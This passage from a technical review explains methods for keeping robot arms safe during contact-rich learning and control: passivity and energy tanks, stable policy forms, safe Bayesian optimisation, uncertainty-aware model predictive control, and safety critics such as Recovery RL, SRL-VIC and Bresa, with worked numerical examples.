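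Under the training conditions, 85.8% of trials succeeded within the force limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller whose gain stayed at the middle of the range. The peg reached its target in 96.5% of trials, so about one trial in nine succeeded but exceeded the limit. When He and Deng made the contact 25% stiffer, the share of trials that succeeded within the limit fell to 32.5%. It fell to zero when they combined the most demanding changes in contact, friction, position and sensor noise.

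It is unclear how much the learned gain contributed. When He and Deng fixed the gain at the middle of each range, safe success in the harder conditions fell by 14 percentage points. But when they replaced the policy's gain requests with a constant request, clipped to the same ranges, the policy kept most of its performance. Giving the policy the force limit as an input had a clearer benefit. At the tightest limit used in training, the policy that received the limit achieved 36.9% safe success, compared with 3.1% for a version that did not.

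### Keeping the rest of the arm clear

VICES controls only the tool, so the elbow can hit something even when the tool moves as intended. *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris, 2021) addresses this with Riemannian motion policies, which describe each of the robot's behaviours separately as a desired acceleration and a weight for how much it matters at that moment. One behaviour pulls the tool toward its setpoint with the learned stiffness, another keeps the joints away from their limits, and others slow any part of the arm that approaches an obstacle. A weighted least-squares calculation combines them into one set of joint accelerations.

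The weight on avoiding an obstacle is v²/r⁴, where v is the speed of approach and r is the distance. Halving the distance multiplies the weight by 16, and the weight is zero when the arm is moving away. Obstacle avoidance brakes the arm instead of pushing it back, so the arm is less likely to get stuck between competing pulls.

Shaw and colleagues assume the controller knows the arm's dynamics and the position and shape of every obstacle exactly. They trained both methods in simulation, then ran each task 100 times with two new obstacles placed at random. A collision or a joint reaching its limit ended the run.

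| Task | Collisions, VICES | Collisions, with motion policies | Mean reward, VICES | Mean reward, with motion policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a path | 56 | 25 | 7,864 | 6,847 |
| Opening a door | 61 | 5 | 1,703 | 1,051 |
| Pushing a block | 93 | 19 | 1,755 | 1,740 |

Reward fell by 38% on the door task, partly because the avoidance behaviours suppressed the posture that the original policy used to open the door quickly. Reward varied greatly between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need intensive tuning and that nothing guarantees stability or freedom from collisions.

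If the robot doesn't know where the obstacles are, it has to react after touching them. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) presents a framework that detects unexpected collisions anywhere on the arm and responds compliantly. The paper reports small contact forces at both the tool and the rest of the arm in wiping experiments on a real robot.

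### Why raising the stiffness adds energy

A spring of stiffness k_c stretched by a distance e stores ½·k_c·e² of energy. If a person holds the tool 3 cm from its setpoint while the stiffness is 200 N/m, the virtual spring stores 0.09 J. If the policy then raises the stiffness to 1,000 N/m, the spring stores 0.45 J, although nothing has moved. The motors will supply the extra 0.36 J when the person lets go, which without damping is enough to accelerate the 2 kg tool to 0.6 m/s. Hitting the example wall at that speed would produce a peak force of about 85 N.

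A policy that is repeatedly soft when something pushes the tool away and stiff when the tool returns adds energy to the motion on every cycle. The tool can then vibrate more and more strongly against a surface, even if contact with that surface would be harmless at either stiffness alone.

Passivity is the property that rules this out. For the impedance law with a fixed setpoint, the stored energy is S = ½·m·ė² + ½·k_c·e². The controlled robot is passive if, over every interval from t₀ to t₁,

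S(t₁) − S(t₀) ≤ ∫ F_ext·ė dt

The right-hand side is the energy that outside forces have put in, and stored energy can grow by at most that amount. Most objects have no motors and are passive too, and two passive systems in contact form another passive system. Passivity therefore prevents such growing vibration without a model of the surface, which makes it attractive for contact.

Differentiating S and substituting the impedance law gives

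dS/dt = F_ext·ė − b·ė² + ½·(dk_c/dt)·e²

When stiffness is constant, the last term is zero and damping can only remove energy, so the robot is passive. Rising stiffness makes the last term add energy, and the robot is then guaranteed to stay passive only while damping removes at least as much. If the tool is still but away from its setpoint, as when it presses steadily against a wall, damping removes nothing and any increase in stiffness breaks this condition.

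### How an energy tank works

An energy tank permits some of these increases by keeping an account. The tank is a number in the controller's memory, measured in joules. It records energy that damping has removed and that the controller may spend later, an idea that *A Passivity-based Approach for Variable Stiffness Control with Dynamical Systems* (2023) applies to variable stiffness. In every control cycle, the controller does the following:

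1. It adds the energy that damping has just removed, b·ė² times the length of the cycle, up to a maximum.
2. It calculates what the requested stiffness increase would cost, ½·(dk_c/dt)·e² times the length of the cycle.
3. If the tank can pay without falling below a minimum, the controller subtracts the cost and raises the stiffness.
4. If the tank cannot pay, the controller sets the rate of stiffness change to zero. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) uses this rule for the handle of a robot guide dog, and lets the tank go on filling in the meantime.

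In the 3 cm example, suppose the tank holds 0.25 J and must keep at least 0.05 J. The policy outputs a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, which would take 0.36 J from the tank, but only 0.20 J is available.

| Event | Stiffness | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Person holds the tool 3 cm from its setpoint | 200 N/m | 0.25 J |
| Stiffness rises until the tank reaches its minimum | 644 N/m | 0.05 J |
| Tool stands still, so the controller blocks any further increase | 644 N/m | 0.05 J |
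| Person moves the tool about, and damping removes 0.16 J | 644 N/m | 0.21 J |
| Tool is again 3 cm from its setpoint, and the increase resumes | 1,000 N/m | 0.05 J |

Passivity holds because the damping and stiffness terms in dS/dt appear with opposite signs in the rate of change of the tank's energy. They cancel when the two rates are added, so the total energy changes only at the rate F_ext·ė. When the tank is full, the controller discards energy, which lowers the total and so preserves passivity.

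The proof still allows large contact forces. The controller passes every command through unchanged until the tank runs low. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) describes this as a trick for proving passivity, of limited significance in unstructured surroundings. A full tank of 1 J could move the 2 kg tool at 1 m/s, and the tool would then hit the example wall with about 141 N. Some designs therefore also limit power, the rate at which the tank may empty.

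Tanks have also performed worse on hardware than in theory. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) reports a test with a 1 J tank in which the robot generated 0.036 J of excess energy at start-up and 1.17 J during an impact, with fast initial motion and chattering. The proposed alternative limits how far the virtual spring can stretch, so that energy enters the spring only when a person pushes. It generated 0.002 J of excess energy at start-up. Limiting the stretch was also the remedy for a distant setpoint, so one mechanism can serve both purposes.

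Dinc and colleagues' controller keeps the robot passive without an energy tank. It adjusts the apparent mass as well as the stiffness, solving a small optimisation problem in each cycle to stay close to the requested values within the limits of passivity. In experiments on a Kinova arm, it followed the requested stiffness more closely than a tank-based controller. It requires an accurate model of the arm and a measurement of the external force. It also cannot raise the stiffness while the tool is stationary away from its setpoint, because changing the apparent mass of a motionless tool frees no energy.

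Moving the setpoint also adds energy. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, shifting it 3 cm away from a resting tool immediately stores 0.45 J, and learned policies move the setpoint constantly. Dinc and colleagues measure velocity relative to the setpoint, so their condition does not count this energy. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts from the tank all the work that the spring does on the arm, whether from a change of stiffness or of setpoint.

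Zhang, Solak and colleagues used this tank to compare ways of combining passivity with learning. A Franka arm had to find its way out of a maze by touch, choosing its movements and its stiffness in two directions. The underlying method, SRL-VIC, adds a learned estimate of danger to variable impedance control. A policy trained without energy limits completed the task in training but easily exceeded the limits when deployed. Training with the limits made a policy use less energy but did not guarantee that it would stay within them. A filter that altered commands whenever the tank ran low did guarantee this, though it can disrupt a policy that has never learned to save energy. The researchers therefore recommend training with energy limits and also using the filter. The limits made training harder, because any violation ended the trial and left the robot less chance to learn the task.

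### Policies that are stable by construction

An energy tank corrects a policy from outside. Another approach restricts the policy's form so that every version is stable, even before training. The policy of Khader, Yin and colleagues (2020) is a weighted mixture of springs and dampers, with the springs pulling toward the goal or toward learned intermediate points. If every stiffness and damping matrix is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that each spring always pulls back and each damper always brakes, the arm settles at the goal when nothing obstructs it. The search algorithm draws candidates from a probability distribution over such matrices only, so it never runs an unstable policy on the robot.

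The guarantee assumes an exactly known arm, a single fixed goal and a passive environment. Under these conditions, a real YuMi robot learned to insert a peg into a hole 0.5 mm wider than the peg. It succeeded in 11 of 15 trials in the twentieth round of learning, after roughly 300 trials. In a simulated version, Khader and colleagues found that an early VICES policy swept across a large part of the workspace, while the stable policies stayed close to the goal from the start. The restriction to stable policies also limits what can be learned. The simulated peg task failed without a well-chosen starting point, and one of three simulated block insertions failed outright, as it did for VICES.

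A mixture of springs can represent only fairly simple behaviour. In 2021 the same group replaced it with a neural network, in *Learning Deep Energy Shaping Policies for Stability-Guaranteed Manipulation*. One part of the network represents an energy landscape shaped like a bowl, with its lowest point at the goal, and the policy pushes the tool downhill. Another part produces damping that is always positive. If V is the energy of the bowl plus the arm's kinetic energy, f_ext is the external force and D the damping matrix, then

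dV/dt = ẋᵀf_ext − ẋᵀDẋ ≤ ẋᵀf_ext

where ẋ is the velocity. This is the passivity condition again, and it holds for any values of the network's weights. The proof does not cover random noise added to the actions, the usual way of exploring in reinforcement learning, so the researchers varied the weights between trials instead.

On a real insertion task with 1 mm of clearance, the success rate fell from 100% to 33.3% as the starting positions spread further from the one used in training. According to the theory, the arm remained stable throughout, but a stable arm can come to rest with the peg on the rim. The guarantee also assumes a passive environment, which is a more serious restriction for care tasks. Khader and colleagues (2021) list people, other robots and motorised mechanisms as exceptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a patient who pulls away while the robot is washing their arm.

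### A passive robot can still press too hard

Passivity limits energy but not contact force. In the wall example, the controller with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m is passive because its stiffness is constant, yet it pressed on the wall with 33 N.

We can convert an energy limit into a limit on impact force only if we know the stiffness of the hardest object the robot might hit. For the example wall, keeping the peak force below 30 N requires keeping the energy below 0.045 J, less than a twentieth of the energy in a 1 J energy tank.

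An energy tank does not limit the force of a steady push. A tool that pushes on a rigid surface without moving does no work, so the energy in the tank is the same whether the force is 10 N or 100 N. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining passivity with explicit force limits. For a steady push, the cap on the distance between tool and setpoint limits the force without a model of the surface. Limiting the force of an impact requires known or learned values for the surface's stiffness and the robot's effective mass.

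## Can a robot improve its controller without testing a dangerous one?

A compliant controller has several settings to choose, such as stiffness, damping and approach speed. The robot often has to find good values by trial, and a bad trial can crack a connector. The robot can reduce this danger by learning a model of how its settings or commands affect the force and estimating how wrong that model might be. It then avoids any trial that would exceed the force limit if the model were off by that much. Many reinforcement learning methods don't use such a model and need other protections.

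### A prediction with an error bar

Suppose a robot must insert a plug without exceeding 30 N of force. A stiffer controller is faster but produces a higher peak force. The robot can use a few recorded insertions to predict the peak force at a stiffness it has not tried. A Gaussian process gives this prediction as a mean and a standard deviation. It treats the forces at different settings as random quantities that are more strongly correlated the closer the settings are. The engineer specifies these correlations with a formula called a kernel. The kernel's length-scale determines how far apart two settings can be before a test of one is of little use in predicting the force at the other.

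Suppose the model predicts 18 ± 4 N at 800 N/m and 24 ± 5 N at 1,200 N/m, where ± denotes one standard deviation. With a safety margin of two standard deviations, the pessimistic predictions are 26 N and 34 N, so the robot may test 800 N/m but not 1,200 N/m.

A test at 800 N/m also changes the prediction at 1,200 N/m. Call the two settings A and B, their predicted means μ_A and μ_B, their standard deviations s_A and s_B, and the covariance of the two predictions c. If the robot measures a force y at A with a sensor noise of standard deviation s_n, the prediction at B becomes:

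new mean = μ_B + c·(y − μ_A)/(s_A² + s_n²)

new variance = s_B² − c²/(s_A² + s_n²)

With a correlation of 0.9, c is 18 N². If the noise is 1 N, the result of the test decides whether the robot may go on to 1,200 N/m:

| Data so far | Prediction at 1,200 N/m | Pessimistic prediction | May the robot test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test at 800 N/m | 24 ± 5 N | 34 N | No |
| 17 N measured at 800 N/m | 22.9 ± 2.4 N | 27.8 N | Yes |
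| 21 N measured at 800 N/m | 27.2 ± 2.4 N | 32.1 N | No |

The formula for the variance does not include the measured force y, so a surprising measurement shifts the mean but leaves the error bar as narrow as an expected one would. The accuracy of the error bar therefore depends on the choice of kernel.

### How SafeOpt widens the safe set

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses this rule to search for better settings. The original version defined safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated the two, so that a robot can minimise insertion time while keeping force under a limit. The search works as follows:

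1. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe, such as a very soft controller.
2. The algorithm models performance and each safety measure with Gaussian processes.
3. It marks a setting as safe if the pessimistic prediction meets every limit. For a force, the upper bound must stay below the maximum, which is how *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) writes the rule.
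4. Among the safe settings, it picks out those that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set.
5. It tests whichever of these is most uncertain, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

The algorithm finally recommends the safe setting with the highest pessimistic estimate of performance. A variant called StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), first enlarges the safe set and then searches it for the best setting.

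Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version on a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm tuned two controller gains for a one-metre move, searching a range that included gains certain to cause a crash. Gains counted as safe if the drone did not fly significantly worse with them than with the initial gains. In 30 tests the algorithm found a much better controller and never tried an unsafe one. The tests are good evidence that the search works on hardware, but they did not involve contact.

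SafeOpt suits controllers with only a few settings because it searches a grid of their possible values. With 20 values per setting, the grid has 400 points for two settings but 64 million for six. So SafeOpt can tune a stiffness and a damping, but not the weights of a neural network.

### What the guarantee assumes

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tested during the run meets every limit. The engineer chooses δ, for example 0.01. After a finite number of tests, the algorithm also comes within a chosen tolerance of the best setting it can safely reach. The robot will not find a faster setting that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones.

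The proof requires a safe starting point and measurement noise with a known bound on its spread. It also requires the true function to be smooth in a specific sense. Each kernel defines a family of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and gives each function in it a norm, which is larger for functions that vary more or faster. The engineer must know an upper bound B on this norm. The required margin, in standard deviations, is then

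B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where σ bounds the noise and γ measures how much the tests so far could have revealed. The margin is never smaller than B, and *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows that it equals B when measurements are free of noise. If the engineer can vouch only for B = 5, the prediction of 18 ± 4 N has a pessimistic value of at least 38 N, and the robot may not test even the softer controller.

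A margin of two standard deviations, as in the plug example and the quadrotor tests, is therefore a shortcut. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a constant margin roughly limits the chance of failure in each test, not over the whole run. A normally distributed error exceeds two standard deviations on the dangerous side about 2.3% of the time, so thirty independent tests at the edge of the safe set would have a 50% chance of at least one violation. Most tests are not at the edge, so the actual chance should be lower, but the shortcut does not guarantee that it stays below 1%.

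Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of uses shortcuts that void the safety guarantee. B, the bound on the norm, is the hardest number to obtain. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), there is currently no way to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge, and numerical experiments with an invalid bound produced significant safety violations. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from data collected during the search. An estimate that is too low can lead to unsafe tests, while one that is too high makes the search overcautious. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) takes a similar approach and adds a proof of safety for its algorithm.

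Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm by using a bound on how steeply the function can change and a bound on the noise. Suppose the robot measures 17 N at 800 N/m, the sensor is at most 1 N off, and the peak force rises by at most 0.03 N for each extra N/m of stiffness. The true force at 800 N/m is then at most 18 N, which is 12 N below the 30 N limit, so every stiffness up to 1,200 N/m is safe. An engineer can discuss this slope with someone who knows the plug, which is hard to do with a norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* argues, however, that estimating the slope is similarly difficult.

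### Why a jam can defeat the guarantee

Suppose the robot has measured 14, 15.5, 17 and 18.5 N at stiffnesses of 600, 700, 800 and 900 N/m. The model predicts 20 ± 1 N at 1,000 N/m, so the pessimistic value is 22 N and the test looks safe. But above 950 N/m the controller is too stiff to let the plug tilt into line with the socket. The plug catches on the rim and the force jumps to 60 N.

Every measurement before the jump fitted a gentle trend. The jump itself has no finite slope, and the usual kernels allow only continuous functions, so no value of B is large enough. The theorem therefore does not apply to this plug. Zhang and colleagues observe that safety proofs based on a single smooth function often fail when contact switches modes, and the same reasoning extends to safe Bayesian optimisation.

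If the plug jams, the cap on the distance between tool and setpoint still limits the steady push, because the cap does not depend on the model. The engineer can also add a safety measure that changes gradually before the jam, such as the sideways force on the plug.

A different plug may need a new safe starting point. Berkenkamp and colleagues extend their method to changing conditions, which they call contexts, and use data from one context to help make predictions in another. The guarantee then requires at least one known safe setting in every context. If a context has none, the algorithm can stop and request input from an expert.

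### Planning with a learned force model

Safe Bayesian optimisation changes a controller's settings between trials, whereas model predictive control uses a model to choose commands during a trial. The controller predicts the results of short sequences of commands, chooses the best sequence that meets the limits, sends the first command in that sequence, and plans again. The model can be learned from data, which helps with tasks that are hard to describe with equations, such as food cutting. *Modelling and Learning Dynamics for Robotic Food-Cutting* (2020) calls food cutting exceptionally difficult to simulate, so the robot must gather its data on real food. In *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control for the Contact-Rich Task of Food Cutting* (2019), Mitsioni, Karayiannidis and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict the motion, used it in a predictive controller, and tested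 the controller on familiar and unfamiliar objects.

If the model also gives an error bar, the controller can require the predicted force plus a margin to stay below the force limit. The margin grows with the model's uncertainty, so the robot moves more cautiously in unfamiliar places. *Model Predictive Impedance Control with Gaussian Processes for Human and Environment Interaction* (Haninger, Hegeler and Peternel, 2022) applied this method to an industrial robot. A person guided the arm through each task up to three times, and a Gaussian process learned to predict the force from the tool's position and orientation. To represent contact, the model used a mean that is flat in free space and rises linearly past the surface. The controller then planned the arm's motion and its apparent mass and damping.

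In the contact tests, Haninger and colleagues set a force limit of 12 N and compared three versions of the controller, averaging three trials for each condition. One version had low damping and no contact constraint. Another applied the uncertainty-tightened force limit. The last required enough damping for the estimated stiffness of the surface:

D ≥ 2ζ√(M·K)

where D is the damping, M the apparent mass, K the surface's stiffness and ζ a safety factor, here 1.2. At the lowest mass of 5 kg and a surface stiffness of 126,000 N/m, this requires about 1,900 N·s/m, nearly four times the 500 N·s/m of the version without constraints.

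On a softer surface in a known position, the three versions performed alike. When the surface's position varied by 1 cm in either direction, the damping rule and the tightened force limit both reduced the peak force. On the stiff surface, the unconstrained version hit harder and bounced off, while the damping rule gave the steadiest contact. The tightened force limit caused more oscillation. Once it became active, the robot pulled back from the surface, and the solver typically could not find a plan that met all the constraints.

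The force limit was also weaker than it sounds. The researchers chose the confidence setting by hand, and in their formula it gives a margin of about half a standard deviation. If the model's error bar is correct, the force still has about a 32% chance of exceeding 12 N at the point where the controller checks it. To save computing time, the controller checked only the last point of each plan. It replanned about every 77 milliseconds, but the force in the wall example peaks about 20 milliseconds after first touch, so the plan has to slow the tool before contact.

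The demonstrations introduced another error. The robot's single force sensor measured the person's push and the surface's resistance together, so the model placed the surface 1 cm too high and underestimated its stiffness. Haninger and colleagues found these errors acceptable for their tasks. An error bar fitted to the same data cannot reveal this bias, because all the data share it.

In a polishing task, a person guided a spindle held by the robot. Penalising vibration during planning reduced fast, unwanted motion by 11% without slowing the person's movement. Keeping impedance high throughout reduced this unwanted motion by 26%, but also reduced the guided movement by about 80%. These figures are for speed, not contact force.

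### Moving gently while the model is poor

Haninger and colleagues began with demonstrations. In *Uncertainty-aware Contact-safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kuo, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2020) had a robot learn its dynamics from scratch. A robot's plans are least reliable at this stage, so they limited the arm's acceleration according to how uncertain the model was about the arm's position.

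As uncertainty grows, the range of permitted accelerations shrinks to as little as 30% of its full width. The range also shifts toward braking, by an amount proportional to the joint's speed. In the experiments, the full range was from −0.2 to 0.2. At high uncertainty it narrows to between −0.06 and 0.06. For a joint turning at 0.5 rad/s, it then shifts by 0.1, to between −0.16 and −0.04, so every permitted acceleration slows the joint.

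Kuo and colleagues first simulated a two-joint arm moving a stick in circles through a bowl of 900 particles. Each run had 12 ten-second trials, with 20 runs per setting. With most settings, the arm learned the task within eight trials, as quickly as without the limits and with significantly lower contact forces. With the most cautious shrinking settings, it never learned the task. The method needed both changes to the limits. With braking alone, the arm still hit the bowl hard after contact had slowed it and the braking had switched off. With shrinking alone, a fast-moving arm could not brake in time.

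A simpler version estimated uncertainty from the total amount of data. It also reduced the forces, but they varied more in several late trials. By then it had plenty of data overall, so it was no more cautious in parts of the bowl that the stick had not yet visited.

On real hardware, the two-joint arm learned to stir cut drinking straws in a metal bowl over 15 trials, with lower joint torques than the version without limits. A four-joint arm then learned to scoop straws from one bowl to another. It managed more than six successful scoops in 40 trials both with and without the limits, but it scattered far fewer straws with them.

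These results suggest that linking acceleration to uncertainty makes accidental contact gentler during learning. The planned paths avoided stiff contact, so the robot hit the bowl only by mistake. A robot that must press hard on a surface would need a different approach. The method sets no force limit and has no proof of safety, and Kuo and colleagues leave the question of safety after learning for future work.

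### Gains that adapt during or between runs

Adaptive control adjusts the stiffness and damping while the robot works. Its proofs usually show that the tracking error and the gains stay bounded, but the bound often depends on unknown quantities, so it does not give a specific force limit such as 30 N.

Iterative learning adjusts the gains between repetitions of the same task. Its proofs usually show that the error shrinks over many repetitions, but individual runs can still violate a safety limit. Suppose a tool rests against a rigid surface with its setpoint 20 mm beyond, and the robot should press with 25 N. It starts with a stiffness of 500 N/m, which produces 10 N. After each run, it changes the stiffness by 80 N/m for every newton of error. The forces in successive runs are 10, 34, 19.6, 28.2 and 23.1 N. They converge on 25 N as the theory predicts, but the second run exceeds the 30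 N limit. A small enough correction would approach the target from below, but the engineer must know the geometry well enough to choose it.

Some methods enforce explicit limits while they adapt. *Safe Online Gain Optimization for Variable Impedance Control* (2021) reports an experiment in which a person pulled at a robot as it picked an object from a shelf. An optimiser adjusted the arm's stiffness, damping and mass, enforcing limits on its position 125 times a second. The arm stayed inside its allowed zone, while one with constant gains did not. It did so by resisting the person more strongly near the edge, which increased the contact force. When a robot washes or dresses someone, limiting force may be more important than limiting position.

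## How can reinforcement learning be made safe during trial and error?

Many reinforcement learning methods have no model to predict whether a trial will be dangerous. Researchers make these methods safer by setting a limit on safety violations, training a second network to identify dangerous actions, or running the riskiest trials in a simulator. These measures reduce violations during training but have not eliminated them.

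### A budget for violations

The simplest precaution is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every violation, but the right size is hard to guess. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to accept violations in exchange for speed, and if it is too large, the robot learns to avoid contact altogether.

A constrained Markov decision process lets the engineer state a limit instead. Each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, for example 1 if the step breaks the force limit and 0 otherwise. The learning problem is then to

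maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·r_t] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ_cᵗ·c_t] ≤ d

where π is the policy, E is the average over many trials and d is the budget. The discount factors γ and γ_c, which are at most 1, make later steps count for less.

The Lagrangian method combines the reward and the constraint in one expression with a weight λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and L falls without limit as λ grows. If it stays within the budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The policy with the highest minimum of L over λ is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the budget.

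To search for it, the algorithm alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for reward minus λ times the cost, and then adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

Here η is a step size. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it.

Suppose a robot can insert a plug slowly, at medium speed or fast, and the budget is five violations per 100 trials. With invented rewards, the score that the policy maximises changes with λ as follows:

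| Approach | Reward | Chance of violation | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 90 | Score at λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Medium | 80 | 5% | 80 | 75.5 | 55 |
| Fast | 90 | 20% | 90 | 72 | −10 |

Training starts with the weight λ at 0, so the robot first learns to go fast. If η is 200 and the algorithm updates λ after every 100 trials, λ rises by 30 each time. After 300 trials, λ reaches 90 and the robot switches to medium speed, which exactly meets the budget. By then, the robot has caused about 60 violations. The budget doesn't limit violations during these trials because it applies only to the policy that training should eventually produce.

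In practice, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) found that the starting value of λ strongly affected the results of Lagrangian training. The best value ranged from 10 to 5,000 across the paper's seven tasks, and searching for it on a real robot will cause further violations. Some developers of VLAs use the same constrained formulation, although their costs need not measure contact force.

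### Why an average is a weak limit

Suppose a safety constraint limits the average contact force to 10 N. A trial with 99 steps at 8 N and one step at 200 N has an average force of 9.92 N, so it satisfies the constraint even if the 200 N step cracks the connector.

Counting violations instead of newtons reveals that step, but the count is still an average over trials. If 20 kinds of socket are equally common, a policy that always violates the limit on one kind and never on the others has a violation rate of 5%. It would meet the budget in the plug example while damaging every socket of that kind. If that kind became more common after training, the violation rate would rise even though the policy had not changed. Zhang similarly criticizes constrained and risk-sensitive methods because their bounds on averages or probabilities weaken when conditions differ from training.

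Risk-sensitive methods place more weight on bad outcomes, for example by limiting the average force over the worst 1% of steps. In the example above that average is 200 N, so the method would reject the policy. The method still needs enough data to estimate how bad the rare outcomes are.

### Estimating danger before each action

A cost budget only influences later trials, so to prevent a dangerous action in the current one, the robot needs to estimate the danger before it acts. A safety critic is a network that does this by estimating the chance of a future violation from the current state and a proposed action.

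A critic can, in principle, detect cases that a force threshold misses, such as when the force on a tool is still below the limit but the tool is moving inward too fast to brake in time. If the training data include similar approaches that end in violations, the critic can learn to predict them.

The critic learns by working backwards from recorded violations. Its estimate Q for a state s and action a should satisfy

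Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[Q(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The factor (1 − c) is there because a violation ends the trial. Training adjusts the network until the two sides agree on the recorded steps, which passes the warning back from the violation to the steps that led to it.

If γ_risk is 1, Q is the probability that the current policy will eventually cause a violation. A smaller γ_risk makes distant violations count for less, so a violation that is certain to happen n steps later adds γ_riskⁿ to Q. This keeps the critic from marking nearly every state as dangerous, but it gives less advance warning of violations.

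### How Recovery RL switches policies

Some methods add the critic's estimate to the training objective as a cost. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead use it to decide which of two policies controls the robot. Their method, Recovery RL, works as follows:

1. Engineers collect examples of violations before training begins. For a simulated task of lifting a block, they steered the gripper toward the block and added random errors near it. This gave 20,000 recorded steps, including 363 violations.
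2. The algorithm trains a safety critic and a recovery policy on this data. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low estimated risk.
3. During training on the task, a task policy that considers only the reward proposes an action.
4. If the estimated risk is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise it carries out an action from the recovery policy.
5. The algorithm updates both policies and the critic. It trains the task policy as though its own proposal had produced the result, so that the policy learns what follows from a dangerous proposal.

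Without the relabelling in step 5, the robot rarely completed the task. Skipping the early training on violations also made the results much worse.

The threshold and the discount factor together determine how early the robot reacts. In one version for the block task, γ_risk was 0.85 and the threshold was 0.35. A violation that is certain to occur in six steps then has a discounted risk of 0.38, which triggers recovery. At seven steps the risk is 0.32, which is still below the threshold.

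Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other safe learning methods on six simulated tasks, running each method ten times. Four tasks involved navigation. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block from among others without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more, and in one it also had to avoid a moving arm. The researchers scored each method by dividing its number of successes by its number of violations, after adding 1 to both. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method. In the block tasks, this held only for a version whose recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's motion.

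Methods with very different results can have the same ratio. A method with 99 successes and nine violations scores 10, and so does a method with nine successes and no violations. In the separate counts for the simple block task, however, Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

In a hardware experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot learned from camera images to move its tool past plastic obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was about three times that of the next best method, with three runs per method. Any contact with an obstacle counted as a violation, as did tipping a block in the block tasks, so none of the experiments tested whether the method can keep contact force below a limit.

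The remaining violations had different causes. In the simple block task, the recovery policy was already in control during at least 95% of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot could not recover in time. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of them, because the critic had not detected the danger.

### SRL-VIC adds compliance and force input

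Recovery RL was developed for tasks where the robot should avoid collisions. *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to a task that requires contact, the maze that a robot explores by touch. The robot must move a 30 mm peg through a channel 50 mm wide and about 70 cm long, with no camera and with heavy balls in the way. It must touch the walls to find the turns and push the balls aside without exceeding a force limit.

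Each action moves the setpoint by up to 3 cm in each of two directions and sets the stiffness in each direction to between 300 and 1,000 N/m. The critic and recovery policy receive the forces and torques at the wrist but not the tool's position, so they cannot memorise where the walls are. The task policy also receives the position, which it needs to find the exit.

The researchers collected 40,018 steps of random movement in the simulated maze, 185 of which contained violations. They then trained SRL-VIC and three alternatives in simulation, with three runs of 1,500 trials each. One alternative had variable stiffness but no critic or recovery policy. The other two had the critic and recovery policy but fixed the stiffness at 300 or 1,000 N/m.

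SRL-VIC completed the maze most often. Only the version with stiffness fixed at 300 N/m caused fewer violations, and it got stuck at the obstacles. At that stiffness, a 3 cm displacement produces only 9 N of force, compared with 30 N at 1,000 N/m. The best alternative to SRL-VIC was variable stiffness without a critic, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the impedance control.

After training, SRL-VIC completed 100 simulated test runs without a violation. Zhang and colleagues then transferred the policy to a real Franka arm, where bolts replaced the balls. It succeeded in four of five trials and got stuck in the other. After further training in simulation with noise added to the sensor readings, it succeeded in all six trials. In a maze with a different shape, the policy couldn't find the exit, but it stayed within the force limit. All the trial and error took place in simulation,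 so the hardware trials tested only safe execution.

The critic gave little advance warning. It used a discount factor of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.7, so a violation certain to follow one action later scored at most 0.65 and did not trigger recovery. An accurate critic would therefore trigger recovery only when the proposed action itself was likely to break the limit. That action could be a movement of several centimetres, and the robot did not run the critic again during it.

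### Bresa checks while the arm is moving

*Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) addresses this gap by separating task learning from a faster safety reflex. The task policy still chooses a movement of up to 3 cm per direction, but the controller divides it into small steps, and the critic checks each step before the robot carries it out. If the estimated risk passes the threshold, the controller abandons the movement and the recovery policy takes over. These checks also catch dangers that arise during the movement, such as a shifting obstacle.

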